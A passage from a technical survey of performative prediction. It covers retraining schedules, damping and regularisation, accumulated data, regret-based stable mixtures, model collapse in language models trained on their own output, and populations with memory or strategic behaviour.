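They also varied how quickly the rounds lengthen, using α = 0.5, 1 and 2. Longer rounds made slower progress at first but eventually gave better results, with far fewer deployments.

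On the credit-scoring simulator, greedy deploy was better at ε = 0.001, which is within the range of the theory. At ε = 100, far outside that range, lazy deploy was much better by number of observations and by number of deployments, and it improved as α grew. The size of that gap may depend on the tuning, because both procedures were given the same initial step size, ignoring ε, and the usual steps were multiplied by 100 after trial runs showed that this saved time. The stable model was located by full retraining, so the comparison could not include a population on which full retraining fails, where small steps would help most.

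These results are compatible with the stabilising effect of small steps, which matters when b is below −1 and a refit overshoots too far. In the estimation task b equals +ε, so a larger move always removes more of the error per deployment. At ε = 0.2, greedy deploy's error is about seven times smaller, but it uses about 160 times as many deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore treat the choice as depending on whether saving data or saving deployments matters more.

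The lazy deploy schedule could be misleading when feedback is strongly self-negating. If round k lasts for k observations, it covers k/(k + 8) of the way to the refit. On the road with b = −1.5, the error shrinks as long as that fraction is below 0.8, which holds through round 31. After round 32, each round magnifies any error left by the noise. The forecast would look settled for dozens of deployments and then begin to swing. The theorem does not apply here, because ρ is 1.5, but an operator who saw the early rounds might reasonably conclude that the system was stable.

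### Pulling towards the old model or towards zero

Instead of counting steps, an operator can refit completely but add a penalty that holds the new model back. Khorsandi and colleagues write down a rule with two such penalties:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₜ‖² + (ω/2)‖θ‖².

The λ term pulls the new model towards the old one, which is called damping, and the ω term pulls it towards zero. In the one-parameter model, each round multiplies the error by

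(b + λ)/(1 + λ + ω),

and the forecast settles, if it settles, at

a/(1 + ω − b).

The end point depends on ω but not on λ, because λ's pull towards the old model disappears once the model stops moving.

| Feedback coefficient b | Multiplier with λ = 1, ω = 0 | End point | Multiplier with λ = 0, ω = 1 | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2a | 0.25 | 0.67a |
| −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.4a | −0.75 | 0.29a |
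| 1.2 | 1.1 | none | 0.6 | 1.25a |

Damping moves the model 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the refit, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as taking few gradient steps. It stops the oscillation at b = −1.5 and keeps the correct end point, but no value of λ helps when b is above 1. The pull towards zero, the penalty in Hardt's video example, works whenever 1 + ω exceeds |b|.

The drawback is a systematic error, since the average outcome at the new end point is 1 + ω times the forecast. On the road with a = 100 and b = −1.5, a penalty of ω = 1 makes the service forecast 28.6 minutes for trips that take 57.1. That forecast would be useless to a driver, but this kind of error might not matter to a platform that only ranks videos.

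The benefit of damping does not show up in worst-case guarantees. Repeating the contraction argument with the λ term gives a factor of (εβ + λ)/(γ + λ), which is larger than ρ if ρ is below 1, and at least 1 otherwise. Khorsandi and colleagues likewise found no improvement in the guaranteed rate over undamped retraining. The bound has to cover self-fulfilling feedback, which damping only slows.

Stopping training early can pull the new model toward the deployed model or toward zero, depending on where training starts. Lazy deploy starts each round from the deployed model (a warm start), so stopping early acts like damping. If the operator instead starts every round from zero and covers a share s of the way to the refit, the next forecast is s(a + bθ), the same as a full refit with the penalty ω = 1/s − 1.

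With η = 0.2 and four steps per round, a warm start in the road example multiplies the error by −0.48 each round and converges to the correct 40 minutes. Starting from zero converges more slowly, with a factor of −0.89, and ends at 31.3 minutes. With b = 1.2, the warm start diverges, while starting from zero converges to about 2a. An operator who changes the starting point to save computing time may therefore change the model the system converges to, unless training runs to completion in each round.

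The pull towards zero also lets gradient steps converge for larger values of b. Hardt shows that in greedy deploy it replaces 1 − b with 1 + ω − b, so sufficiently small steps converge whenever b is below 1 + ω. But the one-parameter model leaves out a possible side effect. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) studies this penalty in linear regression with many features and notes that it may increase reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the outcome only by accident. Feedback can then reinforce those correlations.

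### Calculating the stable model from two refits

When the response is linear, three consecutive models, f₀, f₁ and f₂, are enough to calculate the stable one, as described earlier. Hardt's method also works with the penalty ω in place. If r is the second change, f₂ − f₁, divided by the first, f₁ − f₀, then

b = (1 + ω)r and a = (1 + ω)(f₁ − r·f₀).

The penalty keeps the system under control while the operator measures b, and calculating a/(1 − b) afterwards removes the distortion it caused.

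In the road example, full retraining without a penalty moved the forecast from 42 to 37 and then to 44.5. The changes are −5 and 7.5, so r = b = 7.5/(−5) = −1.5 and a = 37 + 1.5 × 42 = 100. The stable forecast is therefore 100/2.5 = 40, although each retraining moved the forecast further from it. Moving from 42 by the ideal share of the first change, 1/(1 − b) = 0.4, also gives 40.

When b is above 1, the calculated stable forecast may be correct but useless. Suppose people watch a video for 10 + 1.2θ minutes when the forecast is θ. Retraining from 0 gives forecasts of 10 and then 22, from which the operator calculates b = 1.2 and a stable forecast of −50 minutes. Watch time can't be negative, so the response must stop being linear before the forecast reaches that point. The more useful result is a = 10, the part of the watch time that does not depend on the forecast.

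The calculation is also sensitive to errors in b when b is close to 1. Suppose a = 10 and b = 0.9, so the stable forecast is 100, and retraining moves the forecast from 10 to 19. If the operator estimates b as 0.95, the calculated stable forecast is 190, and if the estimate is 0.85, it is 70. For the road, the same error of 0.05 changes the answer by less than 0.05 minutes. So the shortcut is most reliable for self-negating feedback and least reliable for strong self-fulfilling feedback, where ordinary retraining is slow and a shortcut would help most.

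For many predictions at once, Hardt estimates a shared b by dividing the inner product of the two changes by the squared length of the first. If b differs between videos, the operator can calculate it separately for each video whose forecast has changed. If the parameters of a linear model affect each other's data, the feedback is a matrix, and two refits are not enough. The operator then needs one independent change per parameter, plus one more refit, so ten parameters require at least eleven refits.

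### Keeping only the direction

A platform that only ranks videos can control strong feedback without a penalty. In Hardt's normalisation method, it refits, divides all predictions by their overall length, and deploys the result, so the predictions can never grow out of control. Let u be the pattern of quality across videos, scaled to length 1. If the deployed predictions are z, the average watch times are αu + bz, where α is now the strength of the quality signal. Hardt proved that for any b ≥ 0, the angle φ between the predictions and u satisfies

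tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(α + b))ᵗ tan(φ₀/2).

The predictions therefore converge to the direction of quality however strong the feedback is, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Stronger feedback only slows the convergence. If b is nine times α, the factor is 0.9, and the bound guarantees that an angle of 90 degrees falls below 10 degrees within 24 rounds.

Suppose a platform has two videos with qualities 0.6 and 0.8, α = 1 and b = 3, and starts by promoting only the worse one, with predictions of (1, 0). The first refit gives (3.6, 0.8), which becomes (0.98, 0.22) after normalisation. The gap narrows each round, and after seven rounds the better video is ahead, at 0.72 against 0.70. Without normalisation or a penalty, the worse video would have stayed ahead while both predictions grew without limit.

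Normalisation discards the scale of the predictions, so it cannot produce a usable travel time or default probability. The theorem also assumes that feedback is self-fulfilling and equally strong for every video. Hardt extends it to some cases where the strength varies, but only if feedback alone would leave the direction of u unchanged.

This condition matters in practice because some videos may gain more from promotion than others. If b is 5 for the worse video and 3 for the better one, the normalised predictions settle at about (0.95, 0.30), with the worse video on top. A pull towards zero can still get the order right if ω is large enough. The end points are then 0.6/(ω − 4) for the worse video and 0.8/(ω − 2) for the better one, so the difference in feedback matters less as ω grows. Retraining converges once ω exceeds 4, but it ranks the better video first only when ω exceeds 10, so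 it settles on the wrong order for values in between.

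## What retraining on accumulated data changes

Strict full retraining discards old data and refits only to the data that the current model produced. Many operators instead refit to everything they have collected so far. When the model estimates an average, refitting to all the data is identical to taking a gradient step that gets shorter every round, so a complete refit can also be an incremental update.

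### Why the refit becomes a small step

Suppose the operator collects equally many data points in every round of the one-parameter model. Let yₜ be the average outcome while the forecast θₜ is in use. Under squared loss, the best fit to the pool after t rounds is the average of y₁ to yₜ. The forecast in use is already the average of y₁ to yₜ₋₁, so refitting gives

θₜ₊₁ = [(t − 1)θₜ + yₜ]/t = θₜ − (1/t)(θₜ − yₜ).

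When the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on the newest data is θₜ − yₜ, so refitting on the accumulated data is a gradient step of size 1/t. In round 100, the newest data make up 1% of the pool, so they move the forecast 1% of the way to where full retraining would put it.

Since yₜ = a + bθₜ, apart from noise, each refit multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 1 − (1 − b)/t. For large t, this factor is close to e^(−(1 − b)/t), and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/t grows like the natural logarithm of t. Multiplying the factors together therefore gives an error proportional to

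e^(−(1 − b) ln t) = t^(−(1 − b)).

| Feedback coefficient b | Error, newest data only | Error, all data | Rounds to cut the error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | shrinks as 0.5ᵗ | shrinks as t^(−0.5) | 7 with newest data, about 3,200 with all data |
| −1.5 | grows as 1.5ᵗ | shrinks as t^(−2.5) | 6 with all data |
| 1.2 | grows as 1.2ᵗ | grows as t^0.2 | neither succeeds |

On the road with b = −1.5 and a stable forecast of 40 minutes, full retraining from 42 gave 37, 44.5 and 33.25. Refitting on all data gives 37, 40.75, 40.125 and 40.05. The first refit is the same because only one round of data exists, but after that the old data damp the swings. With b = 0.5 there are no swings to damp, and the old data only slow the forecast's approach to its stable value.

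The condition for convergence is b < 1, the same as for small gradient steps and for E-stability in economics. For a forecaster who averages all past outcomes, the notional time in the definition of E-stability is the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Retraining on all accumulated data also avoids the problem in the music and news example, where gradient steps spiralled outward because they moved one forecast ten times as fast as the other. Each refit moves both forecasts the same fraction, 1/t, of the way to their new values, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/√t.

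These results depend on every round bringing the same amount of data. If each round instead brings as much data as all earlier rounds together, the newest data always make up half the pool, and the forecast moves halfway to the value that the newest data alone would give. Each round then multiplies the error by 0.75 for b = 0.5 and by −0.25 for b = −1.5. If an operator's user base is growing quickly, its forecast may therefore converge much faster than in the table.

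### Averaging the last few data sets

A compromise is to keep only some of the old data. Khorsandi and colleagues define Affine Risk Minimizers, methods that refit the model to a weighted combination of past data sets, with weights that add up to 1. They prove that these methods have the same stable models as full retraining, so the choice of weights affects only whether and how fast the sequence of models reaches a stable one.

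The simplest case gives equal weight to the newest two data sets. In the one-parameter model, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = a + b(θₜ + θₜ₋₁)/2.

If the error is multiplied by a factor r each round, r must satisfy r² = (b/2)(r + 1). For b = −1.5, both solutions are complex with modulus 0.87, so the road forecast now converges, and its error shrinks by about 13% per round. For b = 0.5, the larger solution is 0.64, so the error shrinks more slowly than under full retraining, where the factor is 0.5. More generally, averaging the last n data sets converges in this model if and only if b is strictly between −n and 1.

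Accumulating data widens the range much less when the guarantee must hold for every population of a given sensitivity. In the framework based on predictions, full retraining is guaranteed to converge when √σ·M/γ is below 1. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging two data sets raises this limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155. Consecutive pools share a data set, which limits how much the pool can change. Each change in the predictions is at most (√3/2)·√σ·M/γ times the larger of the previous two changes. The theorem uses a stricter definition of sensitivity, which nearly matches the original one only if deployment barely changes how common each data point is. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove convergence for longer windows, but their proven range is widest with two data sets.

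No choice of weights can speed up convergence by much in the worst case. Khorsandi and colleagues constructed a problem on which the error of every method in the class shrinks by a factor of at best about 0.42·√σ·M/γ per round. The earlier limit of ρ/2 per round, which holds under assumptions on parameters, also applies to any weighting of past data, even with an added penalty that pulls each model towards the last one.

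One experiment compared training windows of one, two and four data sets, the most recent half, and all of them, using a credit-scoring simulation in which rejected applicants redraw some of their features. It measured how much a model's loss changed when its own deployment shifted the data, averaged over 500 runs. Going from one data set to two nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds, and some advantage remained after 50 rounds. Further increases in window length helped less and less, while time and memory per round grew in proportion to the window. But a longer window also makes successive models more alike, which by itself reduces the measured change. Some of the early advantage may therefore come from smaller differences between successive models rather than from a model closer to stability.

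### Regret and stable mixtures

When the population responds strongly or abruptly, a sequence of models may have nothing to converge to. Farina and Perdomo prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that refitting on all data still has a guarantee in that case. The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of methods that must choose a model before seeing each round's data.

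In round t, the learner picks θₜ and then faces a loss function ℓₜ, which may depend on that choice. After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over φ of Σ ℓₜ(φ).

A method is no-regret if Regret(T)/T approaches zero for every possible sequence of losses in the class it is designed for.

In the road example, refitting on all data gave forecasts of 42, 37 and 40.75 minutes, and the trips took 37, 44.5 and 38.875 minutes. With half the squared error as the loss, the total loss is about 42. A constant forecast of 40.125 would have lost about 15 on the same trips, so the regret is about 27. The fourth round adds only 0.01 to the regret, so the average per round keeps falling. Full retraining on the newest data is not a no-regret method. In the earlier threshold example, it predicts the wrong outcome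 every time, and its average regret never falls.

As described earlier, an operator can draw each deployed model at random from a mixture, which is stable if no single model would do better on the pooled data. Formally, a mixture is stable up to an excess τ if

average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ min over φ of [average of Risk(φ, D(θ))] + τ,

where both averages are over models θ drawn from the mixture.

The theorem concerns an operator who runs a no-regret method and collects one data point, zₜ, under each model θₜ. The even mixture of all T models is then stable, with an expected excess of at most Regret(T)/T. The proof starts by fixing any alternative model φ and defining two gaps for each round:

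- the observed gap, gₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; φ), on the one data point collected
- the true gap, rₜ = Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)) − Risk(φ, D(θₜ)), on the whole population

The mixture's excess loss over φ is the average of the true gaps, which splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ rₜ = (1/T) Σ (rₜ − gₜ) + (1/T) Σ gₜ.

The last term is at most Regret(T)/T by the definition of regret. The other term is sampling error. The earlier data determine θₜ, and zₜ is then a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so gₜ equals rₜ on average given the earlier data. The differences between gₜ and rₜ therefore average to zero, which leaves only the regret.

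The contraction proof required a limit on how much the data change between two models. The regret-based proof evaluates θₜ and φ on the same data in each round, so it never compares the data from two models and works for any distribution map. The only difficult part is the regret bound, which must hold even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the model, a condition that covers a population reacting to the model.

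Regret bounds for standard methods then give rates for the mixture. Suppose that no gradient is longer than G and that the loss is strongly convex. For refitting on all data, the excess is at most

G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT).

The logarithm arises because one new data point can move the best fit to t points by at most G/(γt). This shift changes the loss by at most about G²/(γt), and summing these bounds over T points gives a multiple of ln T. Gradient descent with step sizes 1/(γt) has exactly the same bound, as the case of an average suggests, where the two methods coincide.

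If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent needs longer steps, proportional to 1/√t. The bound is then 3GΔ/(2√T), where Δ is the greatest distance between two permitted models. If forecasts lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is half the squared error, γ and G are both 1. The first bound then falls below 0.004 after 1,000 rounds, while the second, with Δ = 1, takes about 140,000 rounds to fall that low.

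Squared loss and logistic loss in a model with features are usually not strongly convex at each data point unless the operator adds a penalty. For these losses, the online Newton step, which also estimates curvature from past gradients, achieves an excess of order d·ln T/T, where d is the number of parameters.

These rates require one observation per round, whereas the original finite-sample theorem for full retraining could require billions. The comparison is not quite fair, because in the new result the operator refits to all past data instead of only the newest, and ends with a mixture of models instead of a single one. The bounds above hold only on average over possible samples. A version that holds with high probability adds an error that shrinks only as 1/√T.

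### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem covers a random draw from all the models used so far, and the last model alone may be far from stable. In the threshold example, where the outcome is 1 for forecasts below ½ and 0 otherwise, refitting on all data brings the forecasts close to ½. If the operator then stops updating at a forecast of 0.49, every outcome will be 1, and the best fit to those data is 1. To keep the guarantee, the operator must keep drawing at random from the past models. That may be awkward to defend in a school or hospital, where two people with identical records could get different predictions on the same day.

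Finding a single stable model can be computationally hard, so in general some compromise like this is unavoidable. When feedback is weak, the operator can deploy the average model instead, as described earlier, but Farina and Perdomo prove this only for mixtures that satisfy a slightly stronger condition, which uses gradients in place of losses.

The loss must also be convex. Farina and Perdomo give a counterexample with the loss 1 − (z − θ)² and forecasts between 0 and 1. Suppose the outcome always equals the deployed forecast. Every deployed model then has a loss of 1, the highest possible. On the pooled data from any mixture of these models, a constant forecast of either 0 or 1 would have had a loss at least ¼ lower, so no mixture is close to stable. This loss is artificial because it falls as forecasts get worse, but the theorem also does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not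 convex in their parameters.

Finally, a stable mixture can still perform badly. A stable mixture compares well with the alternatives on the data it produced, but all of them may predict those data poorly. In an earlier example, a stable model was stuck at its upper limit of 10 while outcomes were 16. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that in some constructed cases, stable models have the highest performative risk.

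### Language models trained partly on their own output

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the preceding text. When people publish text that a model wrote, it can enter the training data of the next model. Hardt analyses this as another case of retraining with feedback. Let P* be the next-token probabilities in human text and Pₜ those of the model in round t. If a share bₜ of the new training data comes from the current model and the rest is fresh human text, the training data follow

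(1 − bₜ)P* + bₜPₜ.

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any probabilities, training reproduces this mixture exactly, so

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = bₜ(Pₜ − P*).

The share of model-written text acts as a feedback coefficient between 0 and 1. If this share stays constant and below 1, the error shrinks geometrically. With 10% fresh text in each round, the error falls a hundredfold in 44 rounds.

The model can converge to P* even if the fresh share shrinks towards zero. Hardt proves that a model with some initial error converges if and only if the fresh shares add up to infinity or one round uses only fresh text. With fresh shares of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the sum is infinite, and the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial value. With shares of ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the error never falls below half of its initial value.

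Convergence is slower if the operator keeps all the old data. The current model already matches the pool, so adding more of its own text leaves the pool's probabilities unchanged, and only fresh text moves them. If every round adds r units of fresh text and g units of model-written text, the error shrinks in proportion to

t^(−r/(r + g)).

This is the rate t^(−(1 − b)) from the one-parameter model, where b is the model-written share of each addition. If 10% of each addition is again fresh and the initial pool is as large as one addition, about 66% of the initial error remains after 100 rounds. Training only on each round's new mixture would leave about 0.003%.

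### Replacing and accumulating generated data

Hardt's model leaves out sampling noise. When a model trains only on its own text, b is 1, and with unlimited data the model would stay unchanged. With a finite sample, each new model also picks up that sample's random errors, and nothing corrects them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the resulting decline, known as model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events in the original data disappear and the model's behaviour becomes less varied.

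Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier studies replaced the old data in every round. They compared this with keeping the original data and adding each model's output. In their mathematical example, the first linear model learns from real data, and each later one learns from outcomes that earlier models generated, with fresh random noise. The first model has expected squared error E.

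If each data set replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total after t rounds is tE. If the data accumulate, round i contributes a fraction 1/i of the pool, so its noise enters the squared error with weight 1/i². The total is

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds (π²/6)E, or about 1.64E. The weights 1/i are the step sizes from the start of this section, now applied to noise.

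Accumulation also gives later models more data. To separate this effect from that of keeping the old data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third procedure, which replaces the old data with a new synthetic data set as large as the accumulated pool would be.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a larger set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10E | 2.9E | 1.55E |
| 100 | 100E | 5.2E | 1.63E |
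| Long run | no limit | no limit, logarithmic growth | 1.64E |

A larger sample therefore slows the decline, but only keeping the old data stops it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the same limit holds well beyond linear models.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. Temperature controls how varied the generated text is, and a low temperature favours the most likely words.

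| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulated | Round 4, replaced | Round 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

For the smallest model, replacing the data with a larger synthetic set gave 2.18 in round 4. This falls between the other two results, as the theory predicts. The slight improvement under accumulation probably came from longer training, because a larger pool meant more gradient steps.

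Results varied more for other kinds of model. With a model of molecular shapes, replacement did most of its damage in the first synthetic round, while accumulation kept the loss roughly constant over eight rounds. With replacement, a model of human faces eventually produced nearly the same face every time. Accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier image experiment in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation, apparently when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the whole existing pool.

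Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the linear example still collapses. Ten rounds of real data would reduce the error to about a tenth of E, whereas adding nine synthetic rounds to one real round raises it from E to 1.55E.

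This difference explains much of the disagreement about small amounts of synthetic data. *Context Collapse* describes strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The error can still be bounded, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term "model collapse", notes that under accumulation the share of real data falls towards zero while the error stays bounded. It adds that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of older human text, so they can keep real data in their training sets.

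Researchers have recently turned from whether collapse happens to what controls it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when training uses only synthetic data, and lists accumulation and a sufficient share of real data as remedies. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds two factors from earlier studies, the quality of the first model and sample growth. It also cites a 2026 finding that biased sample selection can speed up collapse. The evidence on the first model's quality is mixed, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied how long they trained theirs and saw no qualitative difference in later rounds.

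Training on all accumulated data reduces sampling noise, but it also preserves more of any bias in the first data set. Suppose a model estimates an average, 10% of each round's data is fresh, the rest comes from the current model, and all rounds are equally large. Training only on the newest round produces a squared error from sampling noise that settles at about 5.3 times that of a model trained on one round of real data. Training on all rounds reduces this ratio to about 0.8 after 100 rounds, and it is still falling. But if the first data set was biased, about two thirds of that bias remains after 100 rounds of accumulation, while training only on the newest round removes almost all of it.

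## Slow populations, outside drift and several learners

The one-parameter model assumes that people react fully to a forecast before the next refit. Many populations are slower than that. Drivers keep to familiar roads for a while, and a loan applicant may need months to build up a credit history. To include this delay, suppose that in each round the average outcome m moves only a fraction k of the way to a + bθ, the level it would eventually reach under the deployed forecast θ:

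new m = (1 − k)m + k(a + bθ).

Full retraining deploys the new m as the next forecast. The forecast in use is the previous m, so each round multiplies the error by

1 − k(1 − b).

This is the multiplier of a gradient step, with k in place of η. A slow population therefore damps the loop as a small step does, and full retraining converges if b is below 1 and k is below 2/(1 − b).

On the road with b = −1.5, suppose trips take 42 minutes, as the service forecasts. If drivers had time to react fully, trip times would fall to 37 minutes. With k = 0.2 they fall only to 41 in the first round, so full retraining deploys a forecast of 41, then 40.5 and 40.25. Gradient steps with η = 0.2 gave the same forecasts when drivers reacted at once.

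If the learner is slow too, the two delays combine. The following stability range is an original calculation. Let e be the error of the forecast and u the distance of m from its stable value. In each round,

new u = (1 − k)u + kbe,

new e = (1 − η)e + η(new u).

Errors that change by a constant factor r per round must satisfy

r² − (2 − η − k + ηkb)r + (1 − η)(1 − k) = 0.

The system leaves the stable range when a solution reaches 1 or −1. Substituting r = 1 gives the upper limit, b = 1, and substituting r = −1 gives the lower one, so the forecast settles if

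−(2 − η)(2 − k)/(ηk) < b < 1.

Complex solutions do not prevent convergence, because their squared modulus, (1 − η)(1 − k), is below 1. When learner and population each move half way, the range is −9 to 1. When either one moves half way and the other moves all the way, the range is −3 to 1. The table shows the long-run factor by which the size of the error changes each round.

| Feedback coefficient b | Both move fully | One moves half way | Both move half way |
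|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| −1.5 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.07 |

A slow population can also hide strong feedback. Suppose drivers on the road move a fifth of the remaining way to their long-run response each month. Each monthly refit then halves the error, and an operator who estimates b from three refits gets 0.5, although the long-run value is −1.5. The stable forecast calculated from the same three refits is still the correct 40 minutes. If the operator retrains once a year, drivers move 93% of the way between refits, and each refit makes the error a third larger, with the opposite sign. The error starts to grow when the interval between refits passes a limit between seven and eight months. An operator who switched from monthly to yearly retraining to save work could therefore start an oscillation that the monthly schedule had prevented.

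When a model has several parameters, a slow population response can make updates diverge. Suppose raising the first of two forecasts by a minute eventually raises the second outcome by 3 minutes, while raising the second forecast by a minute eventually lowers the first outcome by 3. If people react at once, gradient steps with η = 0.1 shrink the error by about 5% per update. If people move only a tenth of the way toward their full response after each update, the same steps make the error spiral outward, growing by about 2% per update. Reducing η to 0.01 makes the forecasts settle again, though very slowly. In this example, small steps work only if they change the forecasts much more slowly than the population responds.

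### The theory of populations with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map Tr, which takes the current distribution d and the deployed model θ and gives the next distribution. They assume that

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖, with ε below 1.

If the operator keeps one model in use, the data converge to a distribution that depends only on that model. A model and a distribution form a stable pair when the distribution stays fixed while the model is in use and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

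Under their theorem, full retraining converges to a unique stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. This follows from comparing two copies of the system. Let S be the distance between their distributions plus the distance between their models. After one round, the distributions differ by at most εS and the refitted models by at most (β/γ)εS, so the new total is at most ε(1 + β/γ)S.

Since β is at least γ, this condition requires ε to be below ½, whereas the theorem for populations without memory allows values up to 1. Brown and colleagues show that the stricter limit is necessary. In their example, the loss is squared error and the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome. Refitting sets θ to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd, and the sequence diverges once ε exceeds ½. This happens because memory accumulates the response. Under a fixed forecast θ, the outcome eventually reaches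 (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so the long-run feedback coefficient is ε/(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 exactly when ε exceeds ½.

The theorem has a surprising gap. Brown and colleagues also describe a population that moves a fraction k of the way to D(θ) each round, like the drivers above. For that population ε is at least 1 − k, so the theorem never applies when k is ½ or less, even if feedback is very weak. The gap comes from using one constant for two effects, and a short original calculation closes it. Let ρ be εβ/γ for the map D alone. In one round, the old part of the data keeps at most 1 − k of the distance between two copies, and the new part adds at most kρ of it, so the distance shrinks to at most

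1 − k(1 − ρ)

of its old value. Full retraining therefore converges for every k above zero whenever ρ is below 1, though slowly if k is small.

Brown and colleagues also analyse leaving each model in place until the data have nearly stopped moving, then refitting. They prove that this converges if ε/(1 − ε) is below γ/(2β), which means ε below ⅓ when β = γ. Coming within δ of the stable model takes on the order of log²(1/δ) rounds, compared with log(1/δ) for refitting every round. The condition includes the factor of 2 because the data haven't fully settled before each refit. If they had, the condition would be the same as for refitting every round. So waiting doesn't widen the range of safe feedback in the worst case, and the road example shows that it can narrow the range for a particular system.

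In another of their models, the population has n equal groups, and each group hears about new models one round later than the group before it. Full retraining and retraining every n rounds both converge if ρ is below 1. In the one-parameter model, refitting every round is then identical to averaging the last n data sets, so it converges for any b between −n and 1. Refitting only after every group has caught up narrows this range to between −1 and 1.

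Brown and colleagues simulated three such groups with the credit-scoring data, at sensitivities of 1, 25 and 75. Waiting required fewer refits at 1 and 25, but refitting every round took less time at all three sensitivities. At 1 and 25, the models also became accurate long before they stopped changing, which suggests that a bank might not need to wait for full convergence. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would be fairer to slow groups. At a sensitivity of 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds with immediate refits, and 2.09% more with waiting. These two figures are too close to favour either schedule.

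Li and Wai (2021) studied gradient steps under greedy deploy in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, where each observation depends on both the previous one and the current model. The gradient is then biased because the data still partly reflect earlier models. They prove that the expected squared error still falls in proportion to 1/t after t observations if ε is below γ/β and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Here ε measures the data's long-run response to the model, so memory does not lower the limit on ε the way it does in Brown and colleagues' theorem.

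The bias has little lasting effect because most of it cancels between successive observations. The rest is proportional to the step size, since the population has time to catch up when the model changes slowly. The proof assumes that the influence of people's starting point fades fast enough and that their behaviour changes smoothly as the model changes. If that influence fades more slowly, the constant in front of 1/t is larger and the steps must be smaller.

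In Li and Wai's credit simulation, applicants improved their features gradually, and only five of them reacted in each round. Slower reactions delayed convergence slightly but did not change the end point. When the bank made several updates for each reaction, the error fell faster per reaction, as expected when feedback is weak and large changes to the model are safe.

### Who adapts to whom

In the cases so far, people react to the current model, however slowly. People who expect a refit may act differently. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that pass it. If the email provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the emails' success depends on the retrained filter, so spammers do best to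 choose emails that will make that filter lenient.

Economists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower chooses the best response. Earlier work on strategic classification always made the learner the leader. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the leader is whichever side is slower. They cite an observed case in which ride-sharing drivers logged off together to create an artificial shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then came back.

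Their theorems assume that the faster side makes many updates for each update of the slower one. A fast learner needs only ordinary training, because the data stay fixed between the population's moves. Full retraining and gradient steps then approach the same best fit and differ only in speed. Whether the whole system settles depends on how the population searches for its best action. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the population's average regret approaches zero, and show that the average losses of both sides approach those of the equilibrium in which the population leads.

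A slow learner can reach the equilibrium in which it leads, but it generally has to do so by deploying slightly altered models and comparing the resulting losses. Slow refitting, if it converges, leads to a stable model, which need not be that equilibrium.

Both sides can do better when the population leads. Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which a learner fits a straight line to predict an outcome from a feature that everyone can raise by up to B. Suppose the true slope is 1, the feature has variance 1 and B is 2. If everyone raises the feature by s, the refitted slope is 1/(1 + s²), so each person's prediction rises by s/(1 + s²). This gain is greatest at s = 1, where it is 0.5, and falls to 0.4 at s = 2 because the learner relies less on the feature. A population that anticipates the refit therefore manipulates less, raising the feature by 1 instead of 2.

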